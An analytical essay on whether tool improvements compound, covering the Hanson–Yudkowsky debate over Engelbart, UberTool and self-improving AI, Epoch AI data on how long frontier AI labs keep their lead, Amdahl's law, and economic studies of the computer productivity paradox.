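The market explanation accounts for the slow spread of the tools. It doesn't explain why Engelbart's own staff, who had already learned to use them, failed to get far ahead of everyone else. It also wouldn't apply to UberTool, which would need hardly any customers until it was ready to operate openly. But an unpopular tool has fewer users to find its faults and suggest improvements, so it gets fewer of Hanson's small insights. Sponsors also lose patience with it. Engelbart came to think that he couldn't blame the market for rejecting something it wasn't ready for.

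### A strong loop that nobody owns

A tool loop can be strong even if no single group is able to keep its gains. Let *k* be the gain ratio for a whole field, and let *f* be the share of the progress a group uses that it makes itself. If the group keeps its improvements secret, its private gain ratio is roughly:

*private gain ratio = f × k*

This is a simplification, because it treats all progress as equally useful for making more progress. But it does show that a loop can be strong even when one group can capture little of the gain.

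| Gain ratio for the whole field | Group makes 1% of its progress | Group makes 50% | Group makes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 2.0 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

If the ratio is 1.2, the field as a whole accelerates as long as its members share what they learn. A group that produces only half of its own progress can't accelerate alone, and one that produces 1% gains almost nothing from using its own improvements in its further work. If the ratio is 0.5, gains die out even for a group that produces all of its own progress.

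Engelbart's laboratory belongs in the 1% column or to the left of it, where the private ratio is close to zero however strong the wider loop is. Its failure to pull ahead is therefore almost no evidence about how strongly computers in general help to improve computers. It isn't a good test of secrecy either, because Engelbart published his ideas, demonstrated them to a thousand people in his profession, lent out copies of the film for years, and lost some of his best staff to Xerox. As Yudkowsky pointed out, computer mice did spread around the world. They spread as part of a broad, slow process that was hard to distinguish from ordinary economic growth, and other people received most of the benefit.

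In a later post, Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger if earlier wins help with later ones or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if firms need each other's products, share standards and learn about each other's work. The earliest form of life of our kind seems to have wiped out every other, but the first farmers and the first industrialists kept far less of the gains for themselves. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

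Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added others, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He argued that to pull ahead, a group has to take over as much as possible of the process that drives its progress. He thought advanced nanotechnology might allow this, because a factory that could build things atom by atom could make its own parts and solar cells. So might an AI that could do the intellectual work of the thousands of engineers outside the group. Either would raise *f*. Hanson replied that he saw no reason for AIs to have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Their disagreement about UberTool became one about whether an AI project could replace the outside world's contribution or would still depend on it.

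### How long an AI company keeps its lead

Today's AI companies resemble UberTool in that they use their own models to help develop the next ones. If one of them could keep the gains to itself, it should eventually start to pull away from the others. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, publishes figures on how long leads last.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks.

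Followers aren't far behind either. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The difference is 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), but two estimates are too few to establish that the gap is widening. The gap between the United States and China is larger and has lasted longer. Every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

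These figures suggest that no company has yet turned an early lead into a growing one. When a firm has released a much better model, rivals have usually matched it within months, and soon afterwards anyone could download a comparable one. Hanson's expectation that information would leak has held up well so far. But leaders keep some advantage, as the American record shows, and if progress speeds up, a constant lag in months can still mean a growing gap in ability.

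The turnover figures also exaggerate how often companies change places, because they are based on rankings of models. When a company replaces its own leading model, that counts as a change at the top even though no rival has caught up. Some changes may also reflect score differences within the index's margin of error.

The figures also don't show why rivals catch up. They may copy published methods, hire each other's staff or train their models on the answers of stronger ones, all of which are leaks in Hanson's sense. They may also make the same discoveries independently because they have similar chips and data. The distinction matters because a company can try to stop leaks through secrecy but can't prevent others from having the same idea.

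The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of data on unreleased models. UberTool's plan was to use its best tools in private and sell little until the end. A company that did this with an AI model would look ordinary in any ranking of released models, and might appear to be falling behind.

The value of a private lead also depends on how much the better model speeds up its owner's work. Suppose a company does all its own research and development, and has a model four months before its rivals have an equally good one. If the model makes research and development 10% faster, the company gains about twelve extra days of progress in that time. If the model doubles the speed, the company gains four extra months, which doubles its lead.

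## Whether gains in office productivity compound

Most people who use computers at work keep accounts, write letters or draw plans rather than develop AI models, and it isn't obvious that the time they save helps build the next generation of tools. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on 25 and 26 November 2008, after several days of talking past each other. In the comments on his post *Surprised by Brains*, about the evolution of human intelligence, Yudkowsky had said he was shocked at how far Hanson relied on ordinary ideas of growth and productivity, as if Engelbart's mouse were comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex.

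On 25 November Yudkowsky sketched one explanation of why Engelbart hadn't taken over the world. In this explanation, a computer gives its user a 10% advantage on various problems, including some problems about computers, but a mouse can't create a better mouse by itself. People still have to do most of the work, so the gain ratio is below 1. Hanson asked in the comments whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, "even at the task of creating better computer tools".

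Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant office work in general. He had started to read Engelbart's 1962 report, which presents computers as a way to make people more intelligent, and 10% was his attempt at a generous figure for that effect. He agreed that a computer makes people far more productive at some tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he cared only about what he called reinvestable improvement, the part of a productivity gain that goes into making tools that make still better tools, and he wrote that office work wasn't a candidate for this.

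### Which gains return to toolmaking

A small gain in productivity can do more than a large one to speed up the making of better tools. Suppose computers let an accounts clerk process ten times as many invoices and let a programmer finish a new compiler 5% sooner. The clerk's gain is much larger, but only the programmer's gain directly makes the next tool available earlier.

Yudkowsky accepted that some uses of computers to improve computers come close to a repeatable cycle, but he doubted that the cycle was strong. People do use programming languages to write better ones. But some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor that works without a mouse, so he asked how far behind computer science would be if nobody had invented the mouse. He expected any delay to come mainly from lower computer sales and less investment by companies, and much less from the loss of a small boost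 to programmers' thinking.

A better tool can also speed up toolmaking by bringing in customers' money. Rosenberg's history of machine tools shows how much toolmakers benefited from orders from gunmakers and bicycle makers. If the mouse persuaded millions more people to buy computers, and manufacturers spent some of the revenue on research, it helped to produce better computers even if using one didn't help any engineer think better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* described a similar route for chips, which help people all over the world write software and design monitors that chip designers then use. Gains in office work can therefore feed back into toolmaking indirectly, and counting only the time that toolmakers save will underestimate the feedback for the industry as a whole.

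### A compiler that improves itself

Yudkowsky's compiler, whose successive versions are 20%, 24% and 24.8% faster than the original, illustrates how an improvement to a toolmaking tool can soon stop leading to others. An ordinary compiler wouldn't get even that far. It turns the same source code into the same machine code however fast it runs, so after the first speed-up it has nothing to add. The series needs a compiler with more possible optimisations to search through than it has time for, so that a faster version finds more of them. If the savings it finds are proportional to its speed, the speed of each version depends on the speed of the version that compiled it:

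*new speed = 1 + 0.2 × old speed*

The gains form a geometric series, so the speed approaches a limit of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

If the gain ratio were 1 instead of 0.2, the speeds would be 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit. That would require the compiler to double its own speed at the first attempt, and later optimisations to be as easy to find as earlier ones. This is unlikely, because a search usually finds the easy savings early.

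The next day Yudkowsky used a simpler version, in which the compiler makes itself 50% faster once and never improves again. He compared this to a 50% rise in an office worker's productivity, which he said shouldn't impress anyone who wants to know whether gains will compound. He was right that the size of the first gain isn't enough to tell. A compiler that gains 5% at first and has a gain ratio of 0.9 also ends up 50% faster.

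Yudkowsky also cited a real program, EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb to design computer circuits and fleets for the space-war game Traveller, and it could revise those rules, including the ones it used for revising rules. It became champion at Traveller without having played against a human before. But its improvements to itself led to fewer and fewer further improvements and eventually stopped, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules.

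Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which had led Lenat to turn to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast amount of everyday knowledge. Either account could explain why a single program stopped improving. EURISKO is still a useful case because its gains died out even though they fed back into the toolmaker more directly than any gains in an office do.

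### How much of writing is typing

In an office, a person does the thinking between one version of a tool and the next. Engelbart had written enthusiastically about cutting and pasting text on a screen. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much better than using a typewriter, but he supposed that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the machine. In that case, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%. Most of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which people do in their heads.

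A short formula, known to computer scientists as Amdahl's law, makes the argument exact. Let *s* be the share of the working time that a tool affects, and let *f* be the number of times faster the tool makes that part. A job that took one hour now takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*f* hours, so the speed of the whole job rises to:

*speed = 1 / (1 − s + s/f)*

The table gives the resulting gain in speed.

| Share of the work affected | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | That part disappears |
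|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.8% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 426% | 900% |

If a writer spends 20% of her time dealing with the typewriter's limitations, a perfect word processor makes her 25% faster, but if she spends only 2%, it makes her about 2% faster. In either case, improving the word processor further can't make her any faster.

The gains from repeatedly improving the same part of a job also shrink quickly. If a report needs 80 hours of thought and 20 of typing, making typing ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 82, a 22% gain in output per hour. Doubling typing speed again cuts the total to 81 hours, a gain of 1.2%. Further gains will keep shrinking unless a later tool shortens the 80 hours of thought.

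The formula also helps with Hanson's question. It implies that a worker who is 10% faster has saved about 9% of her time. That could be right for a novelist, but it is hard to believe for a software or electronics designer, since designers without computers in the 1950s did long calculations and drawings by hand. Testing a program requires a computer, so that part of the job has no earlier version to compare it with. If Yudkowsky's 10% had been an estimate of how much faster computers let people build computer tools, Hanson would have had good reason to reject it. As an estimate of how much better computers make people think, it is harder to check.

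Neither of them had data on how toolmakers spend their time. Yudkowsky said that he was inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart. He also described the shutdown menu of Windows Vista, which forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in and debated for more than a year. The result was a couple of hundred lines of code, so a better text editor would have made almost no difference. He had also met a science-fiction author who went back to a typewriter because his word processor made it too easy to keep polishing. These stories make it plausible that better tools speed up only a small share of some work, but they can't establish that for toolmaking in general.

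A weakness of the formula is that it assumes the job stays the same. With a word processor, a writer may produce five drafts where she used to produce two, and an engineer with a computer may try designs that nobody would have calculated by hand. If the extra attempts lead to better tools, the time saved on the old job understates the gain.

### Better tools and good judgement

Extra attempts are worth more to people who know what to try. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, built a model of this, with a title taken from Steve Jobs's description of the computer. In the simplest version, a worker improves a product in rounds. In each round she has a probability γ (gamma) of spotting something to improve. If she spots something, she makes the improvement and gains a net benefit *M*, which is the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort.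 The work ends the first time she finds nothing to improve. The expected total is:

*V = γM / (1 − γ)*

The three economists call γ "opportunity judgment". A tool such as design software raises *M*, because each improvement takes less effort or turns out better, but it does not change γ. Someone with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and someone with a γ of 0.9 makes nine. If the software adds $100 to the net benefit of each improvement, it is worth $100 to the first person and $900 to the second. The tool and opportunity judgment are therefore complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. The tool and skill at carrying out the work are substitutes, because the software replaces some of that skill.

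This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. In the model, γ acts as a gain ratio, since it is the average number of further improvements that follow from each one. The tool makes every improvement worth more but does not make the next one more likely, so the total rises only once. To change the ratio, a tool would have to help people see what to improve. Some computer tools do this. A profiler, for example, measures which parts of a program take the most time, so a programmer knows where to look. Yudkowsky's picture of the computer as a better typewriter leaves out such tools. If a profiler raised γ from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected number of improvements would rise from four to nine.

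Agrawal and colleagues also model "payoff judgment", the ability to choose the right action once the facts are clear. A doctor gains little from an AI system that improves her diagnoses if she doesn't know how to treat the diseases it finds. This ability usually makes a tool more valuable too. But people put in less effort when they have a better tool, and if they cut back so much that they succeed less often, good payoff judgment makes the tool less valuable to them.

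Evidence that separates judgement from other skills is scarce. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The weaker debaters became clearer, while the stronger ones improved at refutation and made better arguments. The tool may have replaced skill at putting a case into words and amplified judgement about which case to make. This interpretation fits the model, but debating is very different from designing a compiler.

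The model is more fundamentally limited as evidence about compounding because it fixes the quality of the tool from outside, so nothing the worker produces makes her tool better. The work also has to end, because the economists assume that γ is below 1. In the fuller version, they let γ fall as opportunities become harder to find. They point out, however, that generative AI supplies some judgement of both kinds. A tool that raised γ as it improved would behave very differently from a word processor.

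### One bond or a habit of saving

On 5 December, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky tried to clarify what he meant by "recursion" with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After a lecture on compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. Because he plans to spend the $500, his income rises once, to $100,500 a year, and stays there. He thinks this counts as recursion because he has used his earnings to increase his earnings. Yudkowsky compared the self-optimising compiler to this one bond.

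The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. His income would now rise by $5 each year, so his total earnings would accelerate slightly, but Yudkowsky still refused to call it a strong feedback loop. His test for feedback was whether a sudden increase in the total would change the later rate of earning. Suppose the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he keeps buying one $100 bond a year, the windfall makes no lasting difference to his income. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, he buys $5,000 worth of bonds and earns more every year from then on.

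Feedback can also be too weak to matter. If the friend invests 0.1% of all his earnings at 5% interest, his income does compound, but it takes about 14,000 years to double. If he starts with $100,000 in bonds and reinvests 80% of the interest, the bonds grow by 4% a year and double in about eighteen years. These cases differ in degree, and office computing could be anywhere between them.

### From progress over time to progress from progress

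Yudkowsky had expressed the same change as a general rule that replaces the equation *y = f(t)* with *dy/dt = f(y)*, where *y* is progress and *t* is time.

The rule is confusing because *f* gives a level in the first equation and a rate in the second. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used a more careful version for imaginary researchers who run on their own computer chips. Let *y* be the research that toolmakers have done, measured in years of work at their original speed. Let *f(y)* be the speed of the tools this research produces, starting from 1. Without feedback, toolmakers do one year of research every year, while with complete feedback they work as fast as their tools and do *f(y)* years of research every year.

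The table shows what this does to three made-up research curves. In each, the tools at first improve by 10% a year.

| Speed of tools after *y* years of research | Feedback | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(1 + 0.2*y*), research gets harder | None | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| | Complete | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 + 0.1*y*, equal steps | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| | Complete | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
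| e^(0.1*y*), equal percentages | None | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| | Complete | infinite | – | – |

In these curves, better tools never slow anyone down, so feedback always speeds up progress, but the result depends on how hard the research gets. In the top case, even toolmakers who work at the full speed of their tools make only linear progress, so the growth rate falls every year. Yudkowsky told Hanson that if returns are low enough, progress is slower with feedback than without it. That doesn't happen in these curves, but it could in practice if people spent more time learning each new tool than they saved by using it, which was a danger in Engelbart's laboratory.

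No office comes close to complete feedback. If tools speed up only 20% of a toolmaker's work, she can never be more than 25% faster, however good the tools become. The bottom curve then doesn't reach infinity, and tools that would have improved by 10% a year improve by up to 12.5% instead. This is still a growth effect rather than a level effect, because the faster rate lasts as long as each year of research yields the same percentage improvement. The typewriter argument is a good reason not to expect an explosion from word processors, but it doesn't show that they leave the rate of progress unchanged.

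### Hanson's objections

Hanson didn't think the feedback was new. In his comment of 25 November, he observed that many important innovations had let people deliberately change things they previously had to take as given, and that each had opened up ways to improve everything else. He asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to the mind recursive. In December he gave examples from standard growth theory. A larger population has more inventors. Cheaper transport creates larger markets, which allow more specialised firms, and some of those firms specialise in transport and make it cheaper still. Loops like this are common, but lasting rises in the world's growth rate have been very rare.

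In the post that prompted Hanson's comment, Yudkowsky had ranked causes by how much follows from them. Evolution shaped the brain, the brain invented methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge, and people use the knowledge to build bridges. A change near the start of this chain affects everything after it. He wrote that a mouse isn't recursive enough because it helps with particular tasks near the end, and that things would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. On 1 December he argued that inventing farming, which fed more specialists, and rewriting one's own source code are different enough to deserve different words, even if their effects turn out to be similar.

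Hanson then pressed Yudkowsky to define recursion. If it means accelerating growth, nobody can call a process recursive until they know that it accelerates. If it means a loop in which each kind of growth helps the next, many recursive loops don't accelerate. Yudkowsky rejected both meanings and said that adding recursion changes one equation into another. Hanson pointed out that an equation either has this form or doesn't, so it made no sense to say that Engelbart was "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions hadn't sped up his engineering enough to lead to further inventions of the same kind. This claim is sensible, but it is about the strength of a loop, which Hanson had thought they were discussing all along.

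Hanson also objected that the equation left out quantities that even the simplest growth models usually include. Elsewhere in the debate, he explained that economists normally use a single quantity for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. A model that includes only speed implicitly holds the rest constant. Yudkowsky replied that nine women can't have a baby in a month, and that a hundred times as many researchers don't achieve what the same researchers would in a hundred times as many years. A single quantity for labour hides that difference, which matters if computers make each person faster instead of adding more people. Each model suits some questions, but Yudkowsky's leaves out the money, equipment and staff that a toolmaker needs as well as time.

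Hanson's most general objection was to arguing from a range of possible models. Yudkowsky had claimed that an AI that improves itself should either stall or explode, because steady progress would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Hanson compared this to a start-up whose models forecast either very slow or very fast sales growth, and which tells investors that even a 0.1% chance of fast growth makes it a wonderful investment. Investors know that few companies have ever grown that fast. Yudkowsky replied that some have, so no universal law forbids it. He added that bad incentives, regulation and their own size hold firms back, but wouldn't necessarily hold back a single mind. Hanson answered that people take the easiest improvements first, and that this is a more basic cause of diminishing returns than any of those.

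The top curve in the table partly supports Hanson. Steady progress on that curve doesn't need an exact balance, and other curves with diminishing returns would also give tools that keep improving, but more and more slowly. However, Yudkowsky's claim was about human timescales, and a process can avoid both extremes in the equations while still being so slow or so fast that people see it as one or the other.

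### What they disagreed about

Several of these disputes were about words. Farming has the same effects whether or not anyone calls it recursive. The quarrel over 10% shrank once Yudkowsky explained that he didn't mean office work in general. Both men accepted that a feedback loop can die out, and Yudkowsky said outright that recursion isn't the same as accelerating growth.

Whether the gains compound depends on quantities that nobody in the exchange had measured, including the share of toolmakers' time that computers save, how much better the next tools become as a result, and how quickly improvements get harder to find. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is a much more useful framing than whether a loop is recursive.

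His windfall test suggests how to measure those returns. Someone could give a group of toolmakers much better or much worse computers, leave their knowledge as it was, and see how long their next product takes. Yudkowsky imagined doing this to the engineers at Intel and guessed that it would make little difference, though a former employee told him otherwise.

Hanson's last question in that discussion was where the line falls between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one, terms Yudkowsky had used without defining. A gain ratio of 1 is the natural line for an explosion, but ordinary growth has no such line because weaker feedback still multiplies progress from other sources.

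## What computers did to measured productivity

By 2008, when Hanson asked whether a modern office worker was really only 10% more productive, economists had been studying the question for two decades. They had asked office staff to log their time, followed hundreds of companies as they bought computers, and calculated how much computers added to national growth. The gains were surprisingly hard to find. Cal Newport's *Beware of Productivity Paradoxes* quotes an economist who told the *New York Times* in 1991 that white-collar productivity had stagnated despite heavy spending on computers.

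### Offices that lost their support staff

In 1985 Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, began studying large American companies to find out whether their office computers were worth the money. *Office Productivity* (Sassone, 1996) describes 20 departments in five companies, where 1,719 people logged how they spent their working time. Sassone classified each task by the lowest rank of employee who could reasonably do it. Managers spent only 30% of their time on work that needed a manager, and senior professionals spent 42% of theirs on work that needed a senior professional. Both groups spent between a seventh and a fifth of their time on administrative support. Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* reports that senior staff in one marketing department spent more than a day a week making charts and graphs for presentations.

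Sassone thought computers were one of several causes. Many companies paid for them by dismissing support staff, expecting the machines to take over the work. The machines did only some of it, and employees who earned two or three times as much did the rest. Companies also tended to limit the number of employees rather than the total payroll, so a department that could hire one more person usually chose a professional over a secretary.

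He built a small model to show what this could do to output. In it, an office has 4 managers, 20 professionals and 12 support workers, and every hour of management or professional work creates two hours of support work. Managers and professionals have to do any support work that the support workers can't get to.

| Change in the office | Change in professional output |
|---|---|
| Professional work 25% faster | +7% |
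| Professional work 25% faster, half the support staff dismissed | −14% |
| Support work 25% faster, half the support staff dismissed | −5% |
| All work 25% faster | +25% |
| No new tool, six more support workers | +20% |

The first row is another example of Amdahl's law. Professional work takes a third of the hours needed to produce each unit of output, so making it 25% faster cuts the total time by only a fifteenth.

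The second row would look different in productivity statistics. Output falls by 14%, but hours worked fall by 17%, so output per hour rises by about 3%. The payroll falls by only 8%, because the dismissed staff were the lowest paid, so output per dollar of pay falls by 6%. A company could therefore record a small rise in labour productivity while getting less for its money.

Sassone also calculated that a typical department of 91 people could do the same work with about 84 people and a 15.7% smaller payroll if it hired more support staff and fewer professionals. He assumed that unproductive time would fall to 5% for everyone, so part of the saving has nothing to do with computers or staffing. His time logs are good evidence that highly paid people did a lot of routine work, but weaker evidence that computers caused it, because he didn't compare the same offices before and after the computers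 arrived.

More than a quarter of the people in his sample worked in one engineering department. If engineers get faster workstations but lose their secretaries, they have to do their own filing in some of the time they could have spent making better tools.

### Firms that bought more computers

In *Computing Productivity*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2000) followed about 600 of the largest American firms from 1987 to 1994. Together these firms produced around 15% of the country's output. A market research company had interviewed their computer managers at thousands of sites and put a market value on each piece of equipment. Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculated how much each firm's output had grown beyond what its labour and ordinary capital could explain, then tested whether this remainder was larger in firms that had added more computers.

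Computers made up about 1% of these firms' inputs by value. If computers earned only a normal return, 10% more computer capital should have raised output by about 0.1%. The one-year estimates were close to this, but the estimates grew over longer periods. In one version of the analysis, the effect of 10% more computer capital rose from 0.09% over one year to 0.44% over seven. In the version published in 2003, which covers 527 firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that the contribution over five to seven years was up to five times the one-year figure.

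They explain that the computer is the quick and cheap part of the change. The firm also has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work, which takes years. One wholesaler they mention installed a computer system to manage its stock and then rearranged how it handled goods. Its TFP grew by more than 9% a quarter. The total value of its stock hardly changed, because it used the saved space to carry more products, so anyone who looked only at total stock would have missed most of the gain.

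AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox* summarises other work by the pair, in which firms that combined computers with decentralised decision-making were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without reorganising could end up worse off, much like the offices in the second row of Sassone's table.

Measurement error could also explain the rising estimates. Yearly changes in a firm's stock of computers are hard to measure, and random errors matter more over one year than over seven, which would push the short-run estimates down. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt used a statistical method that can correct for such errors, the estimates for one to three years went up and the longer ones stayed about the same. Error may therefore account for part of the pattern, but probably not all of it, because the same analysis of research and development spending found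 no similar upward trend.

The gains were still modest for the firm as a whole. If a firm's computer stock grows by 20% a year, the short-run estimate implies that its output grows 0.2 percentage points faster each year, and the highest long-run estimate implies 0.9. Each purchase seems to raise the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate, and the full effect takes most of a decade. The sample leaves out most banks and insurers, which were among the heaviest users of computers.

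### Solow's remark and the small stock of computers

Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

Stephen Oliner of the Federal Reserve and Daniel Sichel, then at the Brookings Institution, thought there was little to explain. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, used the method behind the growth equation in the first section, but separated computers from other capital:

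*contribution of computers = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock*

Nobody can observe computers' share of income directly, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it from what computers would have to earn to be worth owning, which is a normal return on their value plus the value they lose each year. If the normal return is 10%, a $10,000 building that loses 3% of its value in a year has to earn $1,300, while a $10,000 computer that loses 25% has to earn $3,500. A dollar of computers therefore adds more to the income share than a dollar of buildings, but most of what it earns makes up for its lost value.

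The American stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew 18% to 37% a year over the periods Oliner and Sichel examined. But computers added only 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in business output from 1970 to 1992, because they were a small share of what businesses owned. Even in 1993, they made up just 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings. Counting software and the staff who ran the machines could roughly double the contribution, and counting communications equipment would raise it further. The contribution was still small when Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, or that they produced a lot of output that official statistics missed.

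This explains most of the paradox as Solow put it. An input that earns less than 1% of national income can't transform national productivity unless it contributes far more to output than it earns. But Oliner and Sichel also used this reasoning to make a forecast. They expected computers to remain a small part of the capital stock, so they doubted that buying more of them would cause a big pickup in growth, but the pickup began within two years.

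### The revival and the slowdown

American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s and 2.6% a year in the second. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) returned to the question with the same framework, now counting software and communications equipment as well as computers. They found that the contribution to growth from using information technology had surged.

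They separated this from the contribution of producing information technology. If a factory makes a faster chip with the same workers and machines, its own TFP rises. If an insurance company buys computers containing that chip, its employees have more capital to work with. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel later extended the estimates to 2012 in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). The contributions are in percentage points a year.

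| Period | Using IT | Producing IT | Both | Growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–92, computer hardware only | 0.16 | – | – | – |
| 1991–95 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 1.53% |
| 1996–99 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 1.45 | 2.57% |
| 2004–12 | – | – | 0.64 | just over 1.5% |

The first row measures a contribution to growth in output rather than output per hour, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

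Information technology accounts for about two-thirds of the acceleration between the second and third rows. A table from the San Francisco Fed (2001), based on the same research, puts the share closer to four-fifths. It shows IT production contributing 0.37 points of the acceleration, compared with 0.26 in the figures above, probably because it counts more of the semiconductor industry. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) also traced much of the rise in TFP growth to the industries that make computers and semiconductors.

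Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, went further in 1999. He accepted that productivity had grown enormously in computer manufacturing but saw little sign that computers had raised TFP in the industries that used them. However, TFP growth outside the industries that made IT accounted for between 0.30 and 0.41 points of the acceleration. The method can't identify the cause of that growth, but reorganisation of the kind Brynjolfsson and Hitt described would show up in it.

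Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2008), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, recall that early studies judged information technology relatively unimportant, and that economists changed their minds only after the investment boom of the late 1990s. The economists of 1994 had measured the technology's past contribution well but could infer little from it about the next ten years, like Crafts's hypothetical observer of steam in 1830.

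After 2004 productivity growth slowed again. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the combined contribution of IT was much smaller in 2004–12 than in 1995–2004, and slightly smaller than in 1974–95, though it still made up more than a third of the growth in labour productivity. Part of the decline came from slower TFP growth in each of the industries that make IT. Another part came from companies moving much of their manufacturing abroad. As a share of total business output, American production of computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. If a chip plant moves to Asia, its later improvements no longer count towards American TFP, although American engineers can still buy the chips.

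Byrne and colleagues didn't think the IT revolution was over. They suspected that official price indexes had missed much of the recent progress in microprocessors. They expected labour productivity to grow by about 1.8% a year, or about 2.5% if faster progress in IT spurred innovation elsewhere. Growth stayed closer to 1.5% for the rest of the 2010s.

### The price of computing

Computer prices measure more directly how fast the tools themselves improved. Oliner and Sichel report official price figures for computers of constant quality.

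| Period | Average yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| 1970–75 | 18.6% |
| 1975–80 | 15.0% |
| 1980–85 | 14.7% |
| 1985–90 | 11.0% |
| 1990–93 | 18.3% |

Over the whole period, the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 97%. Engineers designing computers in 1993 had vastly better equipment than their predecessors in 1970, but prices weren't falling any faster. If better computers had greatly helped to make the next ones, and nothing else had changed, prices should have fallen faster each decade. The help may have been real while each generation also became harder to design, or it may have been small, with growing research budgets keeping progress going.

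William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, traced the cost of computation much further back. In a 2007 article on two centuries of computing, he estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did sums by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. He also found that prices had fallen considerably faster than official statistics recorded. Mechanical calculators improved slowly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but progress accelerated sharply around the Second World War and stayed fast.

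Within computing, this was a growth effect, because the faster rate lasted for decades. The change came from replacing gears and relays with electronic parts, which had far more room for improvement. It can't have begun with computers helping engineers to design computers, since hardly any existed at the time.

Computation became trillions of times cheaper, but according to the growth accounts, making and using computers added at most about one and a half percentage points a year to productivity growth. Amdahl's law helps explain the difference. Once arithmetic is nearly free, making it even cheaper saves almost nothing on old tasks, so further benefits have to come from new uses.

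### Why the gains came late

The small stock of computers explains the weak productivity figures before 1995 better than it explains the timing of the boom. Businesses had been buying computers rapidly since the 1970s, and a larger stock of machines cannot account for the TFP growth that appeared outside the IT industries in the late 1990s. Economists have looked for other explanations, and the most influential is the cost of reorganisation.

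Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared computers with electricity in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little besides fuel. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Many owners waited for their old factories to wear out before making this change.

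David's comparison looked prescient when productivity growth picked up a few years later. But it is only one precedent, and it doesn't specify how long a delay should last, so anyone can explain weak results from a new technology by saying that the reorganisation is still to come. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study of firms is better evidence for this explanation because it measures short-run and long-run gains separately within the same companies.

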